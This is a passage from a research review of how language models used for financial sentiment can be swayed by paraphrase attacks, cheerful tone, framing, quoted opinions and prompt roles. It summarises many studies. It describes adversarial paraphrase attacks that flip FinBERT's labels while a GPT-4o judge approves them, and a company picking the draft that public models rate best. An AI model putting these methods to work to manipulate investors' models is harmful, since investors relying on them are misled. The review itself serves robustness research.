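Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested these ideas on PhraseBank sentences whose annotators all agreed on the label. They sampled 200 and kept the 190 that FinBERT labelled correctly. The reference model was a version of Sentence-BERT, a small model for comparing the meanings of sentences. They generated paraphrases with Leippold and Turetken's attack, and a median of 35 per sentence remained after filtering. 185 sentences had enough usable paraphrases to analyse.

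With all the paraphrases available, the verdict flipped for about 39% of the sentences. This is higher than the 30% that tommijohnsen reports for the PhraseBank, but the attacker in that test tried only the three best candidates. The rate rose with the number of paraphrases, from about 11% with four per sentence, chosen at random from those generated, to about 31% with 25.

The simplified theory predicted that 97% would flip. One reason fewer did is that a few dozen paraphrases cover only a small part of what an attacker could write. Another is that the theory assumes small steps. In a separate check, its predictions were accurate up to a distance of about 0.03, but all the real paraphrases were at least about 0.25 from the original. Over longer distances, the target moved less than the theory predicts.

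The theory did better at identifying vulnerable sentences. In pairs where one sentence's verdict flipped within a typical limit on rewording size and the other's didn't, it ranked the first as more vulnerable about 91% of the time. It was less precise at predicting how large a rewording each sentence needed, with a rank correlation of 0.58. That correlation should include only sentences whose verdicts flipped, but the paper reports it for 184 sentences, which is hard to reconcile with a flip rate of 39%. The true flip rate may depend on how large a rewording the researchers allowed.

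λ* itself turned out to be a loose guide. It was typically about 30 times as large as Σ for these paraphrases, which means that the rewordings that moved FinBERT's embedding the most mostly didn't move it towards another label. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also stress that success and failure carry different weight. One paraphrase that works proves that the model has a weak spot, while a failed search only rules out the paraphrases it tried. An investor who tests a model against 35 rewordings and sees no flips hasn't shown that it is safe.

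### Did the meaning really stay the same?

All of these flip rates depend on a person or an automated check judging that the meaning hadn't changed. The 2022 attack relied on lists of words with similar embeddings. In its showcase example, details that a company expects "to be filled in" become details it expects "to be exercised in". An investor would take that for a typing error, so it is hardly an undetectable rewording.

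GPT-4o is a much better writer, but in Leippold and Turetken's method, as tommijohnsen describes it, GPT-4o writes the paraphrases, rates their similarity and checks their sentiment. If it overlooks a change of meaning when writing, it may well overlook the same change when checking. Liu and colleagues had a language model rate how natural their text sounded, and the average was 4.5 out of 5. They also say their text is hard for human evaluators to detect, but they report no ratings by people.

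Embedding similarity can miss a reversal in meaning. Many embedding models place "profit rose 10%" and "profit fell 10%" close together because they share a subject and most of their words, although they mean opposite things to an investor. A reference model with this flaw would accept a paraphrase that reversed the news. GPT-4o's separate sentiment check should catch most such cases, which makes Leippold and Turetken's results more convincing than similarity scores alone would.

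Subtler changes in meaning are harder to rule out. A forecast that sales will "fall between" two figures means the same as one that they will "be between" them, but a hurried reader might pause at the first. If people rejected one in five of the successful paraphrases, and no others took their place, FinBERT's flip rate on the PhraseBank would drop from 30% to 24%, which would still be a serious weakness. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari left out sentences whose sentiment people disagreed about and still found that about 39% flipped, so those sentences can't explain the result either.

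A verdict can also change without anyone trying to manipulate the model. Klement argues that models this sensitive will react to small differences in how journalists at Bloomberg or the *Financial Times* word the same story. If so, a company could get a better or worse label by accident, and investors couldn't treat an odd label as proof of manipulation.

### From one sentence to a whole filing

Investors who use FinBERT on a filing usually combine the labels of many sentences, as Cao and colleagues did for the MD&A. If 100 of an MD&A's 400 sentences are labeled negative, its negative share is 25%. Rewording one of them so that FinBERT no longer labels it negative lowers the share to 24.75%, a change investors are unlikely to notice.

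But a company can reword all 100 sentences with little effort by using a language model. If 30 of them flipped, the score would fall to 17.5%. The 30 comes from the overall flip rate on the PhraseBank and may be too high for negative sentences, since many of the reported flips made the label worse. Still, the calculation shows that length protects a filing against a single clever sentence but not against systematic rewriting.

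Sentences in filings are also longer and more legalistic than those in the test material, and they often contain both good and bad news. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026) compared twelve sentiment models and left call transcripts and regulatory filings to future work. None of the twelve had a statistically significant relationship with the next day's share returns, although several were related to earnings surprises. A very short-term trader may therefore lose little from a flipped label, because the original label was of little use.

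### Would it work on a large model?

None of these attacks targeted a leading general model. One used GPT-4o, but as the judge. A paraphrase succeeded if FinBERT or FinGPT labelled it differently from the original while GPT-4o judged the sentiment unchanged. GPT-4o therefore wasn't misled by the successful paraphrases, and the models of 2026 are considerably more capable. But the method discarded any paraphrase that GPT-4o judged to have changed the sentiment. Some of those may have kept their meaning and misled GPT-4o, so the test can't show how often a rewording that keeps the meaning changes GPT-4o's verdict.

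The eigenvalue theory supports the same conclusion. If the target responded to every rewording exactly as the reference model does, A would equal B and λ* would be 1, so a shift of 0.1 would remain 0.1. The attack depends on the target following meaning less closely than the reference model does. It is therefore weaker against a large model that follows meaning well, though it could still flip the verdict on a sentence already close to the boundary.

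*Hallucination-R1* (2026) cites studies outside finance in which rewording a question without changing its meaning led language models to give worse or inconsistent answers. But a model that reads an entire filing can use the accounts and surrounding text to correct for a misleading sentence, whereas FinBERT is usually given only the sentence.

A company could also try a black-box approach that doesn't depend on embeddings. It could write several versions of its MD&A, ask a public model such as Claude or ChatGPT to rate how favorable each one sounds, and publish the version with the highest score. This would probably find some improvement, because scores vary a little between drafts even when the facts are the same. But the gain might not carry over to an investor's model, which would have its own instructions and perhaps other data.

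## When upbeat language and the numbers disagree, which does a model follow?

A company that has missed analysts' forecasts can report the figure correctly and surround it with confident commentary, hoping the commentary will influence the reader more than the figure does. The paraphrases that misled FinBERT changed how it read a single fact. Here the model gets two conflicting signals, and its forecast depends on how much weight it gives each.

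Only one published experiment seems to have been designed to separate the effects of language and numbers in earnings announcements. Most of the small open models in it responded more to the language, while the largest responded far more to the numbers.

### Why real filings can't settle the question

Companies with good results tend to write more cheerfully, so if a model's forecasts are higher for real announcements with a more upbeat tone, the model may be responding to the results rather than the tone. *Fast Numbers, Slow Language* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score the tone of US earnings calls from 2022 to 2025. Across about 5,000 announcements, tone had a rank correlation of 0.21 with the earnings surprise. The correlation was 0.38 for news articles about the same results, probably because journalists repeat the figures.

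Written releases follow the same pattern. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* covers 221 releases from large US companies. The link between tone scores and the earnings surprise was clearest when earnings were well above or well below the consensus. Claude Opus 4.5's scores also rose with the surprise.

Even a modest correlation can mislead. Suppose that a model's forecast is

forecast = bT + cE

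where T is tone and E is the earnings surprise, both measured in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between them. When tone is one standard deviation more upbeat, the forecast will on average be higher by b + cr. If r is 0.21 and c is 1, a model that ignores tone completely (b = 0) will still seem to respond to it by 0.21.

Statistical controls can remove the effect of the surprise, but not of everything else that managers know. A company may miss the consensus because a large order slipped into the next quarter, and its managers may sound confident because the customer has already signed. A model that raises its forecast after reading their comments is then responding to real information about the company. The most useful cases are also rare, because companies seldom sound gloomy. On a tone scale from −1 to 1, the 221 releases averaged 0.65 with FinBERT and 0.70 with Qwen 2.5,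 an open model from Alibaba.

Removing the figures doesn't solve the problem either. Yu and colleagues replaced every number in the calls with a placeholder, and in another version they put the earnings surprise at the top. GPT-5-mini's tone scores for both versions had rank correlations of about 0.8 with its scores for the original calls, so it seems to have scored mainly the words. But they had asked it to rate tone, not to make a forecast, and a phrase like "a record quarter" reveals the result without a number.

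A proper test has to pair both good and bad results with both upbeat and gloomy language, without the language adding any facts. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs (2025)* studies human analysts in a related way, using rewritten calls that keep the original figures.

### One announcement in eight versions

In *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, Khaybullina (2026) ran such a test with invented announcements. In each one, the company's actual earnings stay fixed and only the stated consensus changes.

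Suppose a company earns $2.00 a share. In one version, analysts expected $1.70, so it beat the consensus by $0.30. In the other, they expected $2.30, so it missed by $0.30. In both versions, last year's earnings are the same, revenue matches expectations and the company leaves its guidance unchanged, so any difference between the model's two forecasts must come from the consensus figure.

The announcement also includes a comment, either upbeat ("I feel optimistic about this announcement") or gloomy ("I feel pessimistic about this announcement"). There are six such pairs, and the prompt labels the comment as opinion with no additional facts. Finally, the share price has risen or fallen by 3% to 12% over the previous 20 days, while the market stayed flat. Combining the two consensus figures, two comments and two price histories gives eight versions.

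Khaybullina built 24 sets of figures in this way. The company makes a loss in half of the sets, and a loss of $2.00 a share is a beat if analysts expected a loss of $2.30. Earnings are lower than a year earlier in half of the sets. The surprise is either 15% of earnings, as in the example, or 2%, which would put the consensus at $1.96 or $2.04. Because the sets vary in these ways, a model can't do well by treating every profit or every annual rise as good news. Placing the facts either before or after the commentary brings the total to 384 scenarios for each model.

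The model has to forecast whether the share will rise or fall relative to the market on the next trading day, and it answers with a single letter. The score comes from the probabilities the model gives to the two letters:

score = P(positive answer) ÷ [P(positive answer) + P(negative answer)]

If the model gives 60% to the positive letter and 20% to the negative one, the score is 75%. Small models often favour a particular letter whatever the question, so Khaybullina asked each question twice, swapping the letters the second time, and averaged the scores.

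The effect of the surprise is then the average score after a beat minus the average score after a miss. The effect of tone is the average score with upbeat comments minus the average with gloomy ones. Subtracting the first from the second shows what happens when the signals conflict. Write UB for the average score of an upbeat beat, UM for an upbeat miss, GB for a gloomy beat and GM for a gloomy miss:

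tone effect = (UB + UM)/2 − (GB + GM)/2
surprise effect = (UB + GB)/2 − (UM + GM)/2
tone effect − surprise effect = UM − GB

A positive result means that the model scored a company that missed and sounded cheerful above a company that beat and sounded gloomy.

### What moved the forecasts

Khaybullina tested six open models with 0.49 to 7.61 billion parameters. Effects are in percentage points. The last column gives the share of beats and misses each model identified correctly when asked directly.

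| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tone | Surprise | Upbeat miss minus gloomy beat | Beat or miss identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.49 | 4.02 | −0.15 | 4.17 | 55.2% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.10 | 0.22 | −0.10 | 0.32 | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.54 | 30.39 | −0.19 | 30.58 | 63.5% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.71 | 6.46 | −0.08 | 6.54 | 51.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.82 | 45.01 | 6.57 | 38.44 | 84.4% |
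| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.61 | 9.84 | 86.80 | −76.96 | 95.8% |

Tone had a larger effect than the surprise in five of the six models. In Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, a miss described in upbeat language scored 38 points higher than a beat described in gloomy language. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gloomy beat scored 77 points higher than the upbeat miss. Recent price moves also had a larger effect than the surprise in the same five models. The gap was widest in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the effect was 16.55 points for price moves and −0.19 for the surprise.

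Tone outweighed the surprise in five of six models, but only Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM2 and Phi-3.5-mini are clear cases. TinyLlama hardly responded to anything in the announcement. Its tone effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and swapping the answer letters moved its score by 63 points on average, so it was mostly choosing a letter. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the tone effect of about 4 points is smaller than the 7.5-point average change caused by an irrelevant detail about an office's colour.

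The size of the tone effect also depends on the answer format. When Khaybullina asked for the words "positive" or "negative" instead of letters, the tone effect on the same scenarios rose from 3.77 to 28.79 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 6.52 to 18.83 in SmolLM2. The surprise effect stayed close to zero in the four smallest models with both formats. The finding that these models barely respond to the surprise is therefore more robust than any one estimate of how much they respond to tone.

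Even Qwen2.5-7B's score was nearly 10 points higher with an upbeat comment, although the prompt stated that the comment contained no facts. That difference is small compared with the effect of a clear beat or miss, but it could affect an investor who uses such scores to rank companies with similar results.

### Recognising a beat and using it

When asked directly whether earnings had beaten or missed the consensus, the four smallest models were right 51% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They mostly couldn't tell what the numbers implied, so they weren't choosing upbeat language over the numbers in any meaningful sense.

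Phi-3.5-mini identified 84% of beats and misses but barely used them in its forecasts. It may compare earnings with the consensus only when asked, or it may make the comparison and give it little weight. The upbeat commentary doesn't seem to be the reason, because with the facts placed first, the earnings surprise moved Phi's score by 6.20 points with commentary and 5.80 without it. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the commentary raised the effect of the surprise from 86.88 to 96.86 points, which suggests that the commentary had somewhat reduced the influence of the figures.

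Giving the earnings surprise little weight may be reasonable. Yu and colleagues found that the surprise no longer predicted returns by the time the market next opened, because traders had already acted on it. The tone of real calls did predict returns from that point, with a correlation of 0.11. A model may therefore have good reason to give weight to managers' tone in general, but a company can exploit this by adding unsupported cheerful language. Giving weight to a comment's tone is harder to defend when the prompt labels the comment as factless opinion.

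Khaybullina observed no share returns, so the experiment measures what moves a forecast but can't test whether the forecast is right. The models also couldn't reason before answering. A model that first writes out that $2.00 is more than $1.70 might rely on the surprise much more, and Phi-3.5-mini seems a likely candidate.

The models were also compressed to take up less memory, which affects the results. On a selection of earlier prompts, compressed and uncompressed versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B differed by an average of 15.6 points, and those of Qwen2.5-1.5B by 6.2 points. Khaybullina deliberately chose varied cases, so these differences aren't typical errors, but they are larger than many of the effects in the table. The figures therefore apply to the particular files tested, not to every version distributed under the same model name.

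Within the Qwen family, the surprise effect was near zero at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and very large at 7 billion. These three models can't establish that bigger models follow the numbers, because they are too few and differ in training as well as size. Phi-3.5-mini had the largest tone effect, although it was the second-largest model.

### Reversing the noun instead of the consensus

A model can also fail to combine words and numbers when they conflict within a single sentence. For example, FinBERT kept its label after 90.85% of Cioboata and Bildea's word swaps, such as "profit" to "loss" or "revenue" to "cost". How serious this failure is depends on how many of the labels should have changed.

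For profits and losses the rule is simple:

direction of the news = sign of the noun × sign of the change

Whether a rise or fall is good news depends on what is changing. A rising profit is good news, but a rising loss is bad news and a falling loss is good news. A model that uses only the verb will give "profit rose" and "loss rose" the same label, and one label will be wrong.

"Cost" doesn't fit this rule, because costs and profit can rise together. If revenue grows from $100 million to $130 million while costs grow from $80 million to $95 million, profit grows from $20 million to $35 million. An analyst who sees only the costs might therefore reasonably call the news neutral.

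Keeping a neutral label can be correct, since neither "Revenue was $10 million" nor "Cost was $10 million" shows whether the figure is good or bad. But this hardly affects the result, because FinBERT had labelled only four of the 317 original sentences neutral. Without them, it kept its label in 285 of 313 cases, or 91.1%.

The cost sentences could matter more, but Cioboata and Bildea don't report results for each kind of swap. It is still possible to work out how much difference they could make. Suppose that x of the swaps didn't really reverse the news, and that FinBERT was right to keep its label in all of them. The error rate among the rest would be

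(288 − x) ÷ (317 − x)

If 100 of the 317 swaps had failed to reverse the news, the rate would be 87%, and if 200 had failed, it would be 75%. It would fall to 50% only if 259 had failed. So the objection makes the headline figure less exact but is unlikely to overturn the finding.

The scoring rule could also make FinBERT look better than it is. Cioboata and Bildea counted any new label as correct, even if the label for a growing loss had only moved from positive to neutral. They also ruled out the explanation that a longer or shorter noun causes errors by shifting the words after it. The swap left the number of tokens unchanged in 96% of cases, and FinBERT kept its label about as often when the number changed.

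Whether large general models make the same mistake is less clear. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, tested 14 models on real news paragraphs that GPT-4.1 had altered, for example by turning a rise into a fall. When the models saw one paragraph and had to judge whether it was true, they did little better than chance, and the best result without examples to learn from was 53.6%. When they also saw the original, they identified the kind of change 85% to 97% of the time.

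The first result is less alarming than it sounds, because a model can interpret "the share fell by 5%" correctly and still be unable to detect from the sentence alone that the share really rose. The second result is more relevant to FinBERT's failure, because it shows that large models can usually detect a reversal when given both versions. It doesn't show that they would also revise a forecast correctly.

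### What text adds once the model has the fundamentals

An investor can give a model the company's financial data along with its prose. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, using 45,964 quarterly reports from 2001 to 2024 and 13 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, five of them specialised for finance. Each model read the MD&A, a set of fundamentals, or both, and scored how well the share was likely to do relative to the market.

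The fundamentals were rankings. They showed where the company stood among others filing on the same day in revenue, earnings, debt, cash flow and similar measures, and in how these had changed over the year. Wang and colleagues then ranked each day's companies by the model's score and by their actual returns, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Averaging their results over the 13 models gives:

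| What the model read | Correlation with first-day return | Correlation with next-day return |
|---|---|---|
| MD&A only | 0.050 | 0.019 |
| Fundamentals only | 0.055 | 0.028 |
| Both | 0.057 | 0.027 |

Correlations this small are normal in forecasting share returns. A few rankings did slightly better than thousands of words of management prose. Adding the rankings to the prose helped more than adding the prose to the rankings, which made almost no difference on average. When Wang and colleagues compared only matching dates, the gain from adding the rankings was 0.0089 for the first day and 0.0098 for the next, both statistically significant.

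The averages don't show how much the models differed. On the first day, nine of the 13 did better with both sources than with fundamentals alone. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B improved from 0.060 to 0.076, while a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 0.053 to 0.026. The text evidently contains useful information, but adding it made some models' results worse overall, possibly because they gave less weight to the rankings when they also had a long report to process.

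An MD&A is full of numbers, so this isn't a test of tone against numbers. The rankings may also have helped by showing how the company compared with others, which its own report can't do, rather than by correcting any slant. The dictionary measure of tone had a first-day correlation of just 0.019, so the models were getting a good deal more from the prose than its tone.

One further test did make the text and the figures conflict. Wang and colleagues removed names and dates from the reports, so that Qwen3-32B couldn't recall what had happened to a company, and then attached another company's rankings. The first-day correlation was 0.072 with the right rankings, 0.062 with the text alone and 0.049 with the wrong rankings. The wrong figures therefore moved the model's scores away from what the text implied, which is evidence that the model uses the figures it gets. The test doesn't show how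 the model would treat a bad figure beside an upbeat explanation.

### The nearest tests on current large models

No one appears to have published an experiment like Khaybullina's on the leading models of 2026. These models can certainly compare $2.00 with $1.70 correctly, so they don't have the smallest models' main problem. They would probably follow a clear surprise in the numbers over upbeat language that contains no facts, as Qwen2.5-7B did. But Phi-3.5-mini's results show that a model can recognise a beat without using it, and we don't know how much the upbeat language would still influence the leading models.

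The conflict is harder to resolve when the model has to find the right comparison itself. Harris (2026), in *Frontier Financial Judgement*, tested 14 AI agents, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on 82 invented news events about semiconductor companies. Professional analysts designed the events and judged whether each was new, how important it was, and whether it was good or bad for the company's value.

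In one article, a company forecast that quarterly revenue would rise 10% from a year earlier. The same forecast implied a fall of at least 9% from the previous quarter, although the company had earlier said revenue would improve. If revenue was 100 a year earlier, the forecast was 110 and the previous quarter's revenue was about 121 or more. The analysts judged this to be bad news of high importance. All 14 agents recognised the forecast as new and called it good news.

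The agents could reason and search the web, but neither ability was enough to protect them. However, this was only one event, and Harris didn't test a version with a neutral headline. The agents may have followed the upbeat comparison or failed to check the previous quarter. Either way, a company that chooses which comparison to put first could benefit.

The agents did better with old claims presented as fresh good news. In one such event, an article repackaged familiar statements about demand for a company's chips, and the analysts judged that it contained nothing new or important. GPT-5.4 matched the analysts' full verdict on 83% of the 18 events with no new information, but the average for all 14 agents was only 58%. Not all of these events were upbeat.

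*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash traded a single share. Each round, the models received an estimate of the share's fair value and eight pieces of commentary. When the commentary was a mix of generic remarks, such as that analysts were concerned or that earnings had beaten expectations, every order the models placed moved the price towards fair value.

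In another condition, all eight comments claimed that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told the models to trade on a lower one. If the estimate was $120 and the share cost $100, a model that applied this correction would value the share at roughly $92 to $96 and sell when it should have bought. The proportion of orders in the right direction fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

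This shows that the models can follow the numbers through a good deal of irrelevant commentary, then abandon them when the commentary gives a reason to distrust them. It doesn't show that they would resist eight cheerful comments, because the generic ones pointed in different directions. Ross and colleagues wrote the arguments against the numbers as market opinion, but a company can make the same kind of argument in its own report, for example by saying that a one-off charge makes its loss look worse than it is. Such explanations are sometimes true, so a model that always ignored them would make worse forecasts.

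## Does framing change the advice a model gives?

Many investors want a recommendation from a model as well as a score. A recommendation depends on an estimate, such as how likely a share is to beat the market, and on a threshold for acting on it. Framing can change the advice by shifting either one.

Framing can come from a company's description of its own results, from opinions it quotes, such as an analyst's rating or a customer's praise, or from the user's prompt. The company writes the description and chooses whom to quote, but it can't write the prompt. Several of the main tests vary only the prompt, so they are better evidence of how sensitive models are to framing in general than of how much a company could gain from it.

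### The same odds as a gain or a loss

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on 240 risky decisions. In one, a user is thinking of putting $8,000 of $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. One prompt gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and another gives the same odds as a 40% chance that there won't be one. Each decision was presented with four different chances of success, each in gain, loss and neutral wording, for a total of 2,880 prompts. The models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

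The recommendation differed between the gain and loss wordings in 2,153 of 6,644 matched groups, or 32.41%. Only 42 of those groups switched between yes and no, and the other 98.1% moved to or from "uncertain". In 1,301 groups the answer went from uncertain with the gain wording to no with the loss wording, and in 681 it went from yes to uncertain. The loss wording therefore made the advice more cautious in at least 92% of the groups where it changed.

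The advice can be unstable even though full reversals are rare. A model that can answer "uncertain" has one threshold between yes and uncertain and another between uncertain and no. A modest shift can move an answer across one threshold, but a full reversal requires a shift large enough to cross both. An investor who buys only on a yes would act differently in all 681 groups that went from yes to uncertain.

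GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, changed its answer most often, in 63.33% of groups. The other six models ranged from 21.58% for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B to 33.40% for GPT-5 and averaged about 27%. Finance accounts for 60 of the 240 decisions, and the rest concern healthcare, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. Zhang and colleagues don't give a separate rate for finance, so the 32.41% average across all seven models doesn't measure how often framing changes investment advice.

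Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so some of the changes could be random. Zhang and colleagues checked this with three of the models and 32 of the decisions, using more conversational wording. Repeated answers to the same prompt disagreed 7.12% of the time, while answers to the gain and loss versions disagreed 34.32% of the time. Framing therefore explains most of the disagreement between the two versions.

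Restating the odds in a standard form that gives both the chance of success and the chance of failure almost removed the framing effect. The share of changed recommendations fell from 34.20% to 6.68%. A large drop is expected because the gain and loss versions become the same text, and the remaining 6.68% is about what repeated answers produce anyway. Telling the models to work out both probabilities and ignore the phrasing helped much less, leaving 22.83% of recommendations changed. The standard form also requires a stated probability, which a company doesn't provide when it merely calls a bad year "transitional".

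Some of the models' sensitivity to framing may be reasonable. A user who mentions the chance of failure may be worried about failing, and a good adviser would take that into account. The same sensitivity to a company's wording is harder to defend, since the company chooses its emphasis to make a good impression.

### Why reasoning models did better on gambles

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) reached a more reassuring result in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. They asked 20 models to choose between pairs of gambles and found two distinct groups. Models trained in mathematical reasoning, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were largely insensitive to the order of the options and to whether they were framed as gains or losses. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were sensitive to both.

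The two studies more likely disagree because their tests measure different things than because they tested different models. Model differences can't fully explain the disagreement, since both tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. It changed its advice in 32.56% of the groups in Zhang and colleagues' test.

In one of the three pairs that Ge and colleagues used, the model chooses between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain 3,500. In the loss version, it chooses between an 80% chance of losing 5,000 and a certain loss of 3,500. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000 on average. A model that wants the best average result should therefore gamble on the win and accept the certain loss. The loss version doesn't describe the same outcome in other words, as the startup prompts do. It reverses the outcome, so the best choice reverses too. Ge and colleagues score consistency as

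consistency = 1 − average of |P(gain) − (1 − P(loss))|

where P(gain) and P(loss) are how often the model picks the gamble in each version. A model that always gambles on the win and never on the loss has P(gain) = 1 and P(loss) = 0, which gives full consistency. So does a model that does the opposite, taking the certain win and gambling on the loss, although it gets a worse average result both times. A high score alone therefore doesn't show good judgement. The reasoning models did also choose well, since the correlation between their choices and those of a perfect payoff-maximiser was between 0.86 and 1.

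The gambles also state every payoff and don't allow "uncertain" as an answer, so a model can answer them by arithmetic. The startup prompt gives a probability but no payoffs, which leaves more room for the wording to matter. The reasoning models look steady in both studies if only switches between yes and no are counted. Gemini 2.5 Pro switched in 0.21% of groups and GPT-5 in 1.47%. But some of their "uncertain" answers might have been reversals if the models had been forced to choose.

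Decisions about shares usually resemble the startup more than the gambles. A reasoning model can calculate from a filing that margins fell, but no filing gives the odds and payoffs of owning the share next year. The resistance that Ge and colleagues found should help most when the answer can be calculated from the figures alone.

### Framing in the text itself

The closest evidence on reframing the facts of a case, as a company does, comes from outside finance. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote moral dilemmas, medical emergencies, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations while keeping the facts the same. To push the model away from its original decision, they emphasised different values, stressed short-term or long-term consequences, or made one option more vivid. They also tested neutral paraphrases.

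These are the averages for three open models with seven or eight billion parameters:

| Change to the text | Decisions that flipped | Flips after a plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on different values | 41% | 20% |
| Short-term or long-term consequences | 30% | 20% |
| More vivid wording | 13% | 15% |

Hwang and colleagues report an overall flip rate of 28.6%, but much of that occurs because any rewording can change these small models' answers. Compared with simple paraphrasing, emphasising different values raised the flip rate by about 21 percentage points and changing the time horizon raised it by about 11, while vivid wording did not raise it. They found similar patterns in larger and closed models.

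Companies use similar kinds of emphasis. A company that has cut a tenth of its staff can write about discipline or about lost capacity, and one with falling profits can write about the next decade. If the results carry over to finance, which nobody has shown, changing the emphasis should help a company more than using colourful language.

### Other people's opinions

In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) tested whether models adopt opinions they find in a financial document. They collected 8,868 analysts' reports on companies, each about 4,000 tokens long, with the analyst's rating in the first sentence. The ratings were 72% bullish, 27% neutral and 0.3% bearish. Nineteen models gave their own ratings after reading the reports in three versions, with the analyst's rating kept, removed or replaced by a false one.

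Even without the rating, the models usually agreed with the analyst. GPT-5.1 did so 87.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 79.5% of the time. This may not be deference, since the rest of the report still contains the analyst's arguments, and a model that called every share bullish would have agreed 72% of the time. Including the rating, a single sentence, raised agreement to 94.6% for GPT-5.1 and 90.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. For GPT-5.1, that cut disagreements by more than half.

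The false ratings are a harder test because they can contradict the analysis that follows. GPT-5.1 gave the same rating as the false one in 33.5% of reports, GPT-4.1 in 48.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 35.9%. Some of these matches would have happened by chance. But a false rating always differs from the analyst's true rating, so a model that never saw it could match it only by disagreeing with the analyst. GPT-5.1 did so in about 12.6% of reports when it hadn't seen the false rating, so the false sentence must have changed its rating in roughly 20% of reports or more. The same calculation shows no clear effect for Google's Gemma 7B, which matched 11.5% of false ratings and disagreed with the analyst in 12.4% of reports.

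The analysts' ratings weren't accurate enough to justify giving them weight. Hu and Zhao used later share returns to label about 30% of the reports bullish, 30% bearish and 40% neutral. The ratings matched those labels 33% of the time, which is no better than choosing at random. When given the ratings, most models did about as well as the analysts.

Hu and Zhao then removed every sentence that contained a word from a standard list of strongly opinionated words. GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 33.6% to 34.2% and GPT-4.1's from 33.9% to 35.9%. The best model, the small open Yi-1.5-9B, reached 37.7%, which Hu and Zhao point out is more accurate than the analysts. Removing opinions made the models more independent but not good at picking shares, since a model that answered "neutral" every time would have been right 40% of the time.

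A company doesn't write analysts' reports, but it can quote a favourable rating or a satisfied customer in its own announcement. Fin-Bias suggests that one sentence of opinion can outweigh some of the analysis around it. But the largest effects came from false ratings, and inventing an analyst's rating would be lying rather than framing. A model might also discount a quotation that the company had selected, but Hu and Zhao didn't test this.

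### How far the user's own wording moves a score

Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *The Analyst in the Prompt*, measured how the user's side influences a model's scores. They gave 12 open models 3,575 annual and quarterly reports from large US companies and assigned each model a role. One prompt began, "You are an activist short-seller skeptical of management narratives", and others described roles such as a long-term shareholder or a risk manager. Each model returned two scores from −1 to +1. The instructions said that one score must reflect only the evidence, regardless of the user, while the other could reflect the user's preferences.

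The role still shifted the score, which was supposed to be neutral. For the four roles in the main comparison, which had particularly strong effects, the average shift was 0.20, or a tenth of the scale. It ranged from 0.02 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.40 for Llama 3.1 8B, and larger models weren't reliably less affected. For example, Coca-Cola's report for the third quarter of 2023 disclosed $15.4 billion in cash and short-term investments and a tax dispute worth billions. One model gave the report a positive score in the role of a long-term shareholder and a negative score in the role of a short seller.

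Software first searched each report for the eight most relevant passages, so a role could change the score by changing what the model read. A search on behalf of a short seller, for example, returned more warnings about risk. Asaad and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the same passages for every role. They found that 69% of the shift remained, so most of the effect came from how the models interpreted the text.

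The investor's outlook had less effect when it was assigned to the user instead of the model. The typical shift was 73% smaller when the model acted as a neutral analyst for a user who worried about losses than when it played the short seller. Part of that reduction may come from the content of the prompts. The short seller's role included an instruction to look for hidden liabilities, while the user's profile only described what the user cared about.

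Changing the role affected the companies' scores more than their ranking. When Asaad and colleagues ranked the filings within each role, shares in the top fifth outperformed those in the bottom fifth by an average of about 3 percentage points over the following year. The choice of role may therefore matter little to an investor who uses the same prompt for every company and buys the highest-ranked shares, but it could change the advice considerably for one who buys whenever a score passes a fixed level.

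Some of the user's influence is appropriate, because good advice depends on the person. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), prompts that mentioned financial hardship were associated with a recommended saving rate about 10 percentage points lower, which is sensible for someone who needs the cash now. The short seller's role is a problem only because it affected a score meant to describe the filing.

A company can't control the role in a user's prompt. A sceptical role could cancel the benefit of the company's upbeat language, and an enthusiastic one could add to it. The audit used each filing as the company wrote it, so it can't show whether a sceptical role also makes a model less responsive to the company's slant.

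### When the choice moves but the estimate doesn't

In all of these tests, framing might change what a model estimates or how it uses that estimate. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) separates these two effects. Eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, repeatedly chose between a bond that always pays $3 and a stock that pays either $10 or −$10. A good stock pays $10 three times in four, and a bad one pays $10 one time in four. The model isn't told which kind it has, but it sees the payoff after each of six rounds and then states the probability that the stock is good.

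There is a correct answer to compare with that estimate. After k payoffs of $10 in n rounds, the probability that the stock is good is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + 3ⁿ⁻²ᵏ)

One payoff of $10 in the first round gives 75%, and a second gives 90%. There is also a best choice for each probability. A good stock pays $5 on average and a bad one loses $5, so

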